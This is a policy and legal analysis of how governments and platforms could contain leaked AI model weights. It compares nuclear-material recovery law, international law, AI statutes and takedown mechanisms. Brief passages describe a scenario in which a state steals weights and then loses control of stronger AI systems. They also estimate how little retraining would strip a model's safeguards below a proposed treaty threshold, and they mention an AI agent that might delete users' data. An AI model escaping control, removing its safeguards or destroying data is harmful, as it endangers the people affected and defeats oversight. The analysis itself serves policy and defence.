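# After the notification: containing and taking down leaked AI model weights

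## Why can stolen nuclear material be returned when copied model weights cannot?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Developing a leading model, by contrast, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed.

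Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access that developers can give outsiders. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, customers can use it through an app or send it requests from their own software, but they cannot get the weights. From the fifth level on, anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call such models open source, but most come without their training code or data, so "open-weight" is more accurate.

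Leaked weights are weights that left their developer's control without its consent, through theft, an insider's disclosure or a mistake. Once a leaked file is on the open internet, strangers can run it, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, just as they can with an open-weight model. Unlike a leak, a planned release lets the developer first filter dangerous material out of the training data, give auditors full access, or release the model to progressively larger groups and watch for trouble. A leaked model is also likely to be stronger than an open-weight one, since closed models are on average more capable. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although weights that developers had shared in confidence have reached the public.

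When a state tells other governments that plutonium or enriched uranium is missing, under treaty law they should help find it and send it back. No treaty in force was written for a state that reports a leak of model weights from one of its companies. The nuclear rule would not work for weights, because it depends on physical properties that a file does not have.

### Recovery and return in the nuclear treaty

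The rule is in Article 5 of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM), in force since 1987. The original text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), covers plutonium, uranium-233, enriched uranium and natural uranium in forms other than ore, but only when used for peaceful purposes. A 2005 amendment, in effect since 2016, widened the treaty and renamed it the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005). The amended text expressly excludes material that a state uses or retains for military purposes, so it does not cover the core of a stolen warhead.

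In the original version of Article 5, paragraph 1, each state names a central authority and a point of contact responsible for coordinating "recovery and response operations" after an unauthorized removal. The amended version requires only a point of contact for matters within the treaty's scope.

Paragraph 2 contains the main duty, which applies after a theft, robbery or other unlawful taking, or a credible threat of one. Parties must then cooperate and assist "to the maximum feasible extent" in recovering and protecting the material. The same sentence limits this duty to help that a state has requested, that is feasible, and that accords with the helper's national law. Lawyers call this a duty of conduct because it requires a defined effort, whereas a duty of result requires a defined outcome.

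The sub-paragraphs fill in what the effort consists of:

- Under (a), a party takes appropriate steps to inform other states "as soon as possible" if they appear to it to be concerned, and where appropriate the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear activity. The informing state judges for itself who is concerned.
- Under (b), the states concerned exchange information, as appropriate, with a view to protecting threatened material, verifying the integrity of the shipping container, or recovering what the thief took. The shipping container gives a fair idea of what the drafters had in mind.
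- Items (i) and (ii) oblige those states to coordinate through diplomatic and other agreed channels, and to render assistance if another state requests it.
- Item (iii) obliges them to "ensure the return" of the material.

The word "ensure" commits states to a result, and the amendment narrowed what that commitment covers. The 1980 wording covers the return of material "stolen or missing", which, read literally, commits states to returning material nobody has found. The amended wording covers "recovered" material. States must therefore try to find the material, but they are obliged to return it only once they have it. A closing sentence lets the states concerned decide how to implement this. The article sets no deadline in days, no budget and no standing team.

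Article 6 also requires states to protect information they receive in confidence under the treaty. They do not have to share information that would jeopardize their own security or the protection of their nuclear material.

The amendment also put a duty on the state that lost the material. Under the new Article 2A, each party must run a protection regime whose aims include "rapid and comprehensive measures" to locate missing or stolen material and, where appropriate, recover it. If the material turns up abroad, the state proceeds under Article 5. Under one of the treaty's Fundamental Principles, which apply as far as is reasonable and practicable, licence holders and authorities should prepare and practise contingency plans for unauthorized removal.

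Much of this could easily be rewritten for software. No state has agreed to do so, so this is my inference, but governments could clearly name contact points, warn one another, share technical details and coordinate over a leaked model much as they would over missing uranium. Only the words "recover" and "return" pose a problem.

### How often nuclear material comes back

Even for nuclear material, recovery is far from certain. The best figures come from the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states report voluntarily. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. Of these, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, almost 55% of them during authorized transport. Nuclear Engineering International adds that the material is still missing in more than 59% of the transport cases, which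 works out to roughly 240 of about 400.

Those low recovery figures cover radioactive objects in general, so they are weak evidence of how well Article 5 works. Most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources from industry, laboratories and hospitals, which thieves may take for their resale or scrap value. Common isotopes in these sources, such as iridium-192 and caesium-137, are not "nuclear material" under the CPPNM.

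They also combine deadly sources with much less dangerous ones. The IAEA ranks radioactive sources from Category 1, the most dangerous, to Category 5. According to *Category of Radioactive Sources*, from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), being close to an unshielded Category 1 source for between a few minutes and an hour would probably be fatal. In a fact sheet, the IAEA (2019) called the recovery rate for Categories 1 to 3 "high" and credited authorities' concerted efforts to find them. For most incidents in Categories 4 and 5, it had no follow-up report of a recovery, which may mean that nobody found the source or that nobody reported finding it.

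The figures for 2024, though small, show the same pattern. JAEA's *IAEAのインシデント及び不正取引データベース(ITDB)に係る2025年版ファクトシートの概要*, a Japanese summary of the IAEA's 2025 fact sheet, counts 20 thefts among that year's 147 incidents. Eighteen involved Category 4 or 5 sources, and ten of those stayed missing. The other two involved Category 2 or 3 sources, and the authorities recovered both. However, in a separate case of unclear intent, a Category 2 source was still missing when the state filed its report. In the United States, most lost or stolen sources are quickly found, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Protection and Security of Radiation Sources*.

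The recovery rate for stolen weapons-usable material is unknown because nobody knows how much was never intercepted. The IAEA listed 12 incidents with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium among the trafficking cases of 1993 to 2018. Most involved gram quantities, and in some the seized material appeared to be a sample from a larger stock. *Global Incidents and Trafficking 2016*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, points out that states have no binding obligation to report even the most dangerous losses to the IAEA's database, and that the IAEA publishes only summary statistics.

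With those reservations, the data suggest that authorities often recover dangerous sources when they try hard. They are searching for a specific object, and if they don't find it, the amount missing does not grow after the theft.

### The same tests for a file

A stolen canister of uranium can be in only one place at a time, and it is missing from where it was stored, so a stock check can reveal the theft. Copying model weights leaves the original file on the developer's servers, so investigators have to infer the theft from access logs or unusual network traffic.

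The size of model weights offers little protection against copying. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Sending it takes a little over 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or about two and a quarter hours at 1 gigabit per second. Compressing the model to 4 bits per parameter halves these times. Even without compression, if every holder keeps passing the file to one new holder at a time at the faster speed, the number of copies doubles every 800 seconds and grows from one to 512 in two hours. A government that notifies its partners "as soon as possible" could easily take longer than that to draft the message, although real thieves may also go slower, to escape notice or because they lack such fast connections.

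Nuclear material also comes in a measurable quantity. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* lists 1.5 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium from the Luch research association, which a police investigation in Russia found in May 1992. Investigators can compare the weight and enrichment level of seized material with a plant's records. If 1.5 kilograms are missing and police find 0.1, then 1.4 are still missing, and a later seizure can account for the rest. Some plants keep poor records, and a sample may come from a stock that nobody has measured, but that stock is still finite. Copies of a file have no fixed total. Investigators can use a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, to prove that a seized copy is identical to the original, but not to find out how many other copies exist.

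Radiation makes it possible to search for nuclear material from a distance, although shielding can defeat a detector. The IAEA noted that reports of stray material rose between 2003 and 2005, just as more radiation monitors were installed at borders and scrapyards. A drive full of model weights emits nothing that distinguishes it from any other drive, and if the thief has encrypted the file, its contents look like random noise even to an inspector who opens it. A leaked model's behaviour and the hardware it needs can reveal it, but only once somebody runs it or offers it to others.

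The most important difference is that a thief can return model weights and still keep a copy, whereas police who recover a canister of nuclear material take it away from the thief. The developer still has the original weights, but it has lost exclusive control of them, and getting a drive back does not restore that. Even if the holder really does delete the leaked file, this does not remove any derivative they may already have made from it. A derivative is a model built from the leaked weights by compression, further training, merging or the removal of safeguards.

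The nearest equivalent of recovery would therefore be deletion by every holder, and here the arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose 500 people hold a copy and each, independently of the others, deletes it with probability 0.99. The chance that no copy survives is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066,

or about two thirds of one percent. On average five copies remain, and any one of them is enough to start the spread again. With five holders instead of 500, the same diligence would succeed 95% of the time. To reach 95% with 500 holders, each of them could fail no more than about once in 10,000.

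The formula assumes that holders act independently, which they may not. If they act alike, for example because one employer or one court can bind them all, the odds that every copy is deleted are better than the formula gives. But holders also differ in their willingness to delete, and if even one never will, the chance is zero whatever the other 499 do. The person who stole the file is the most likely to refuse.

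By contrast, if each of 500 stolen uranium canisters has the same 0.99 chance of being recovered, then on average 495 come back and the amount of uranium in the wrong hands falls by 99%. Each recovery reduces that amount even if others fail. Deleting copies of weights still helps, since five holders can do less harm than 500 if they do not share them. But a state could not ensure that no copy survives, and it could not prove that none had. Any duty modelled on Article 5 would therefore have to aim at containment, meaning measures that limit further copying, distribution or use of leaked weights without recovering them.

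### Private possession and public posting

How well a leak can be contained depends first on who has the weights. A thief or a few recipients may be holding them privately, or someone may have posted them publicly, where anyone who finds them can download them.

When stolen weights are held privately, there are fewer holders to pursue, but they are also the least likely to cooperate, such as a criminal group, a rival company or a foreign intelligence service. No hosting platform (a service that stores and serves files its users upload, such as Hugging Face, GitHub or ModelScope) has a copy to remove. Governments would have to rely on criminal investigation, seizure where they can reach the hardware, pressure on a state that shelters the thief, and perhaps help from compute providers, the companies that rent out the processors on which large models run. Keeping the theft quiet has some value,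 because a thief who wants an advantage over competitors has a reason not to share the file, and a public alarm would tell other interested buyers that a copy exists.

After weights are posted publicly, secrecy loses most of its value, but the companies hosting the file can now be asked to remove it. The file is subject to the host's terms of service, and a platform can take it down within its own systems even if nobody ever identifies the thief. However, the number of people holding copies is now unknown and probably growing.

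Bengio and colleagues find that once weights are available for public download, no one can roll back all the existing copies. They add that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still remove a model, which makes copies harder to find and puts "a significant barrier" in the way of many casual malicious users. Motivated actors can still get the file if someone has rehosted it or kept it on a local disk. Bengio and colleagues are writing about models whose developers released them on purpose, but they expect stolen weights to pose similar risks, and downloading works the same way no matter who uploaded the file. They do not quantify the barrier, so its size has to be judged from the record of past removals.

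Someone who privately holds stolen weights can make them public with a single upload, deliberately or through carelessness, and taking the files down later does not make the weights private again. While the weights are privately held, preventing that upload is therefore at least as urgent as finding the thief.

Nuclear law also has a rule for harm that returning material cannot fix. Under paragraph 3 of the amended Article 5, a state that suffers sabotage of its nuclear material or facilities must take steps to inform the states likely to be radiologically affected, so that they can minimize or mitigate the consequences. A party that receives a request for help must promptly decide whether it can provide it, and say on what terms. The 1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency (the Assistance Convention) also covers help after such an event.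 A publicly posted model is more like a radioactive release than a stolen canister, because other countries can limit the exposure but have nothing to send back.

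## Do current laws or proposed treaties require anything beyond reporting a leak?

Once the state of origin (the state from whose territory or companies the weights leaked) has told other governments about a leak, existing rules require very little of those governments or the company. General international law requires a state to repair harm only if the state has broken a rule, and a state whose company suffers a leak often has not. The AI laws in Europe, the United States and China mostly require the developer to inform its own regulator. Published proposals focus mostly on preventing anyone from building or stealing dangerous models.

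### What a state owes after breaking a rule

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The 59 articles are not a treaty, but international courts often treat them as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding.

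Under Article 2, a state is responsible only for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Most leaks from a private company would not be attributable to a state. If an engineer carries the file out of the building, or a badly configured server exposes it, that is the conduct of the engineer or the company. It would become the state's conduct only in special cases, such as if the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its control (Article 8), or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own (Article 11). Regulating a company or buying its services would not normally be enough.

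A state can also be responsible for its own government's failure to act. If a regulator learned of a serious security flaw and did nothing for six months, that inaction would be easy to attribute to the state because the regulator is one of its organs. But under Article 13 the obligation must have bound the state at the time, and no treaty specifically obliges states to make AI companies guard their weights. A state that wanted to complain would have to rely on a general duty to prevent cross-border harm, and it is uncertain whether that duty extends to a data file.

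If a state is responsible, it must stop the wrongful act if it is continuing, and offer guarantees against repetition if circumstances require them (Article 30). It must also make full reparation. This includes restoring the situation that existed before the act, unless that is materially impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit (Article 35). The state must also compensate for any financial damage that restitution does not repair, including lost profits that the victim can establish (Article 36). For any remaining injury, it may owe an acknowledgement or an apology.

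These rules fit best when a foreign government steals the weights, for example when its intelligence service copies them from a developer. The state of origin is then the victim, but it must still show a breach, and lawyers disagree about whether espionage as such violates international law. Even if it does, the state that took the weights could argue that it has nothing to stop, because the copying took a few hours and, under Article 14, a completed act does not continue merely because its effects do. The victim could answer that keeping and running the model is itself a continuing wrong. No international court has ruled on this for model weights.

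Once copies have spread, nobody can restore the developer's exclusive control, but Article 35 excuses a state from restitution only "to the extent" that it is impossible. By that wording, a state that stole the weights would still have to delete the copies it holds, though the deletion would be hard to prove. It would also have to pay compensation for the remaining loss. The sum could be large given what leading models cost, although Article 39 allows it to be reduced if the developer was negligent.

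None of this obliges other states to help. The articles contain one general duty to cooperate, in Article 41, but it does not cover the theft of a file. It applies only to serious breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules that no state may set aside, such as the bans on genocide and aggression.

A state with leaked copies on servers in its territory could have a separate duty. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A notification would make the host state aware of the copies. It is much less clear that hosting them violates another state's rights, rather than a company's property rights. The ruling also does not specify what steps a host state must take about a file.

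### Preventing harm from lawful activities

Training a powerful model is generally lawful, so the Commission's other set of 2001 articles may look more promising. Those articles, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), cover activities that international law does not prohibit but that risk significant harm abroad, such as running a chemical plant near a border. According to a United Nations document from the drafting process, prevention of this kind lies outside the law of state responsibility. The duties therefore apply without proof that the state of origin did wrong.

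The activity requires authorization from the state of origin. Before deciding whether to grant it, that state must assess the risk, notify the states likely to suffer harm, and wait up to six months for their response. Article 16 also requires it to develop contingency plans for emergencies, in cooperation with those states and international organizations where appropriate.

In an emergency, Article 17 requires the state of origin to notify the states at risk "without delay and by the most expeditious means" and to give them all the relevant information it has. Under Article 13, the states concerned must inform the public at risk about the danger. Under Article 4, they must cooperate in good faith on prevention and, as necessary, seek help from international organizations.

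Applied to a leak, these rules would require a response plan, fast notice with technical details, and a public warning. They would not require anyone to take a file down, or a state to answer another's request for help. Article 14 would also let the state of origin withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, and a developer might well argue that the data needed to recognize its model is such a secret.

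The articles probably do not apply to weights. Article 1 covers only activities that risk harm "through their physical consequences". Unlike a chlorine cloud, which crosses a border by itself, a leaked model usually harms someone only after another person decides to use it, say for a cyberattack on a hospital, and the physical consequences come from the attack. There is an argument that the articles do apply, because their definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm, and a developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon arguably creates such a risk. The narrower reading seems more natural, since the wider one would bring almost any trade in dangerous tools under the articles.

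The articles are also not binding as a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) recalls that the Commission recommended a convention based on them, but states have not concluded one. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the Assembly "took note" of the draft. According to a United Nations commentary on an earlier draft, however, the International Court of Justice confirmed in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the underlying principle, the prevention of transboundary harm, is part of international law. A state that violates that principle breaks a legal rule, so the duties of cessation and reparation would apply.

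The Assembly's 2006 resolution has an annex of principles on who should bear the losses from hazardous activities, and these go further on the response. Under Principle 5, the state of origin should promptly notify the affected states and, together with the operator, ensure that appropriate response measures are taken. Affected states should take all feasible measures to mitigate the damage. The states concerned should also seek help from others where appropriate, though nobody is required to provide it. Of the general rules, this comes closest to covering what happens after a notification. But the Assembly only commended the principles to governments, and their drafters were thinking of industrial accidents.

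### AI laws in the EU, the United States and China

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act covers developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those developers are based. A voluntary Code of Practice shows them how they can comply. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the Code's reporting deadlines, which are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights (their unauthorized transfer out of the developer's systems). A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay it.

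The EU AI Act goes a little beyond reporting. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must report possible corrective measures along with serious incidents. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. After a leak, a developer can withdraw its own product, but it does not control the copy that somebody else posted. Withdrawing the official version could even leave the leaked copy as the only one in circulation.

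Gardhouse and colleagues find that relatively little of the Act deals with malicious misuse, but that the Code requires extensive cybersecurity measures. Those measures matter mostly before a leak. The Act also has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses such as education and the courts, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The statute counts the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If nobody has been harmed, a developer whose dangerous model is stolen therefore does not have to report the theft itself, let alone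 try to contain the copies.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Zhang and colleagues describe its text as nearly identical to California's, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. Both laws are meant to let the state respond quickly, but neither specifies what the state should do about copies on servers in another country.

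Generally, only an act of Congress could override these state laws, and the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026. Even if Congress gave the government power to block dangerous models, an order against the developer alone, like a European recall, would not bind whoever holds a leaked copy.

China has done the most to include AI in a general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into four phases: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, providers should monitor continuously,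 act quickly once an emergency starts and review their response afterwards.

The guidelines are advice for providers of AI services, and Zhang and colleagues mention AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models among the incidents they cover, but not stolen weights. Their own suggestions for the response phase include fixing the fault, reporting it and restricting access to the model, which a developer can do on its own servers but not on a thief's. Containing a leak is part of incident response, which they say they care about less than prevention.

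Chinese authorities have nevertheless shown that they can react to software already in circulation. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Regulators restricted its deployment at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and the national cybersecurity response team warned that it might delete emails and important production data. A government could issue similar warnings and restrictions after a leak. But the restrictions on OpenClaw applied to state-controlled bodies, so the episode is little evidence of how well restrictions would work on criminals or users abroad.

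### Two proposals

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), written before California and New York passed their laws, describes a scenario in which weights are stolen. An American developer has a model that makes its AI research about ten times faster, and plans to pause until it has adequate safeguards. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses them to build stronger systems. It then either loses control of those systems or uses them to attack other countries.

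Nearly all of Wasil and colleagues' advice on stolen weights concerns the time before the theft. They say intelligence agencies should look for signs that a foreign actor knows about the model and plans to steal it. The government could order a security lockdown of the data centre, negotiate with the suspected attacker, disrupt its cyber operations or move the most dangerous research into a secure national laboratory. About what to do after a theft, they say only that the weights cannot be "unreleased", that the government has few options, and that it may need to coordinate internationally with every actor that has the weights. They do list steps for the first 48 hours in a different scenario, where a developer is losing control of its own model.

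This emphasis makes sense for the case they chose, in which a hostile state keeps the weights to itself, but it makes less sense for a file that someone has posted publicly. Some of their general recommendations would also help after a leak, such as written response plans, regular drills and a way to alert other countries quickly.

The most detailed treaty text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Owners of large clusters of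 AI chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

Articles II to XV of the draft contain no clause on stolen or leaked weights. Article XI sets short deadlines for when one party questions another's compliance. The other party must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Scher and colleagues chose five days because the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit of ten seemed too slow for digital developments. Someone can copy leaked weights in minutes, so even 36 hours is a long time to respond to a leak.

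Article XII permits "protective actions" against anyone who is developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies a state must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The article could apply to a thief who used stolen weights to build something much stronger. But it does not require states to act, and it would probably not cover someone who only ran a stolen model that fell short of superintelligence.

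The draft's limits on training would still partly contain a leaked model. In their notes on Article IV, Scher and colleagues concede that it isn't feasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public. The draft would instead ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model, and chip monitoring would make that ban hard to break in secret.

Smaller changes would escape these limits. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word, in the training text. Retraining a model with one trillion parameters on ten million tokens, or 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, would therefore take

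6 × 10^12 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^19 operations.

That is 0.6% of the threshold at which the draft requires approval, and it could well be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

The thief could also run the model without being monitored, because the draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100 chips from monitoring. A 16-chip cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model of one terabyte. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments need to control its use as well as further training, which would take more invasive measures than their framework contains. The draft would also create another place from which weights could leak, because parties would have to give the coalition's technical body, on request, copies of models from monitored training runs.

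### Who would have to do what

Almost every duty in these laws and proposals falls on the developer or the state of origin, but the copies may be on servers in other countries. None of them requires a state to help contain a leaked model when another state asks, a duty that Article 5 of the CPPNM imposes for stolen nuclear material. The table below assumes the weights leaked from a private company. "None" means no specific duty of that kind.

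| Text | Who must act, and when | Removal | Warning | Assistance between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility articles, 2001 | A state that broke an international rule, after the breach | By inference, deletion of copies the state holds | None | Only for serious breaches of peremptory norms |
| Prevention articles, 2001 (doubtful for weights) | State of origin: plans in advance, notice without delay | None | States and public at risk | Cooperation on prevention, but no duty to grant a request |
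| Loss principles, 2006 (not binding) | State of origin and affected states, promptly after an incident | Only "appropriate" response measures | Affected states | States should seek help; none must give it |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer, within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code | Commission may ask the developer to withdraw or recall | Regulators | None |
| California, SB 53 | Large developer, within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | None | State or public safety authorities | None |
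| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large developer, within 72 hours | None | State authorities | None |
| China's plans and guidelines, as Zhang and colleagues describe them | Authorities and AI providers, across four phases | None described for leaked weights | Early warning, but no rule described for leaks | None described |
| Wasil and colleagues (proposal) | US government, mainly before a theft | None; weights cannot be "unreleased" | Channels for urgent alerts abroad | Coordination with all holders may be necessary |
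| Scher and colleagues (proposal) | Parties, continuously through limits on chips and training | None | None for leaks | Protective action permitted, not required |

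## On what legal ground, and by what steps, could a platform be asked to remove leaked weights?

No law was written specifically for leaked weights, so a government that wants them removed has to use laws on copyright, trade secrets or terrorist content, or appeal to the platform's own rules.

In a hypothetical case, the weights of an American company's unreleased model leak, the United States notifies its partners, and an official at France's contact point finds the file in a public Hugging Face repository. Hugging Face belongs to a Delaware corporation but serves users in the EU, so removal requests under both American and European law are worth trying.

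### Identifying the file

The developer can supply checksums of the original files to help identify the leaked copy. The repository's address is not enough, because anyone can upload a worthless file under a famous name. Hugging Face displays a checksum for each large file it stores, so the official can compare the checksums without downloading a terabyte. If the uploader has changed even one number in the file, the checksums will differ and the developer will need other ways to recognize its model.

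The request also needs a statement from the company that it did not authorize the upload. The official can send both to the address Hugging Face has published for EU authorities, according to *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*, a page from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms.

Asking for removal is risky because it confirms that the file is genuine. Hugging Face keeps a public collection of the takedown notices it receives. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, counted ten there in November 2023, one partly redacted. A published notice that named the model and its files would help people search for other copies, so the official should ask the platform to redact the notice or delay publishing it.

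### Copyright notices

Under Section 512 of US copyright law, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) added in 1998, a platform is not liable for damages over infringing files that users upload if, among other conditions, it removes them "expeditiously" after a proper notice. In the notice, the sender must identify the work and the file, state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized, and declare under penalty of perjury that they act for the copyright owner. The French official therefore cannot send a notice without the developer's authorization.

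The developer probably does not own a copyright in the weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that weights are largely not copyrightable. American copyright requires a human author, and the 2024 version of their article compares weights to AI-generated text and images, because a partly random and largely automated process determines the final numbers. A court could also treat the weights as purely functional, like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, which copyright does not protect. A developer could answer that its staff chose the data, the design and the training goals, much as a photographer chooses the scene and the light. But those choices only very indirectly determine the value of any one of the billions of numbers.

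A copyright claim may be stronger for other files in the leak. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) counts software code among the parts of a model that copyright could plausibly protect. But if a takedown notice were based on the code, the uploader could still repost the weights alone.

A book publisher might have a stronger copyright claim to leaked weights than the company that trained the model. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), if a model contains a copy of a book in the legal sense and reproduces it on request, then downloading the weights makes another infringing copy. Whether a model contains such a copy depends on how much of the book it has encoded and in what form. A developer is unlikely to ask a publisher to make this argument, because it would also apply to the copy on the developer's own servers.

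Another possible ground is the EU's special right for databases, which protects investment and does not require a creative author. In *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, Sousa e Silva (2024) asks whether this right covers weights. They may not qualify, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that investment in creating data, as opposed to collecting it, does not count, and training arguably creates the weights. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU, unless the EU has agreed to extend it to their country, so it would not help the American company in this example.

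Despite these doubts, a copyright notice may well work at first, because a platform risks a lawsuit if it ignores a valid notice and risks very little by removing a stranger's upload. But the removal may not last if the legal theory is weak. Gorwa and Veale describe how GitHub took down youtube-dl, a tool for downloading videos, after a notice from the American recording industry in October 2020. That notice relied on a different part of the DMCA, the ban on tools that circumvent copy protection. After a public outcry and legal advice that the ban did not apply, GitHub restored the tool and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar claims.

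### Trade secrets

Trade secret law fits stolen weights much better. It protects valuable information that a company has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, and it does not require an author. Sokhansanj contrasts stealing a model with distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Those answers are hard to call secret because any customer can obtain them, while weights on a developer's internal servers are easier to call secret. American law provides for prosecution under the Economic Espionage Act, civil suits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and sanctions on foreign thieves under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act.

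None of these laws has a notice procedure like the DMCA's, so the developer has to persuade a court. A warning letter puts little pressure on the platform, because Section 230 of the Communications Act shields American platforms from most claims over users' content. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, but Congress specified that the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not count as an intellectual property law for the purposes of other federal statutes. A platform that ignored the letter would therefore probably owe no damages under that Act.

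Delay also weakens the trade secret claim, because information that is widely available is no longer secret. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against a man who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs, partly because the program had spread so widely that the secret was probably already lost. A developer that finds its weights online has to get to court before they spread that widely.

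### Notices and orders under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers any content that breaks EU law or a member state's law. EU countries prohibit the unlawful disclosure of trade secrets, so a notice under Article 16 of the DSA could rely on trade secret law without a lawsuit. Anyone can send a notice, including the French official. The notice must explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location.

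A platform becomes liable for illegal content only if it knows about the content and fails to act swiftly. Gorwa and Veale explain that a notice creates that knowledge if it is precise enough for a "diligent economic operator" to recognize the problem without a detailed legal or factual examination. An unsupported claim that a file is stolen would probably fail this test. Matching checksums, a statement from the developer and confirmation from the state of origin would make a much stronger case, although no court appears to have applied the test to leaked weights.

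If a court or authority orders the removal, the platform does not have to make that judgement itself. Article 9 of the DSA sets out what such an order must contain and requires the platform to report without undue delay whether and when it complied. The article creates no new power to issue orders, but French law already allows a judge to order measures to stop harm caused by online content. Gorwa and Veale, writing about a draft of the AI Act, also expected AI regulators to gain takedown powers through the EU's product safety rules. It is unclear whether those powers would cover a model that nobody has lawfully put on the market.

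### Export control

Export rules are meant to protect security, and they let a state act without waiting for the developer. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it.

If a similar control applied, it could bind the platform as well as the uploader. American export regulations forbid anyone from storing or transferring a controlled item that they know is involved in a violation, and an official letter would give the platform that knowledge. But the regulations generally do not cover published software and technology, and a platform could argue that a file anyone can download has been published, even if a thief uploaded it.

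The United States has used export law this way before. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed to take down plans for a 3D-printed pistol, citing arms export rules. The company complied and later sued, arguing that the government was violating its freedom of speech. An order to remove model weights would probably face the same argument.

### Why models are harder to moderate than ordinary content

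A moderator can watch a video and decide whether it breaks a rule. Gorwa and Veale give two reasons why it is harder to decide this about a model.

Models contain content that nobody can see by opening the file. They can memorize parts of their training data. Researchers found that GPT-J, an open-weight language model, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. Models can also reconstruct information that never appeared in one place, for example by combining scattered facts into a biography of a private person. A platform may discover such material only after many people have used the model.

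A model is also a tool with many possible uses, so a platform has to decide which uses matter. It can look at what the developer intended, which is often written in the model's description. It can wait for evidence of misuse, which requires monitoring the world outside the platform. Or it can judge what the model could do, which requires technical testing and foresight. Gorwa and Veale compare these approaches to legal rules based on intent, knowledge and strict liability.

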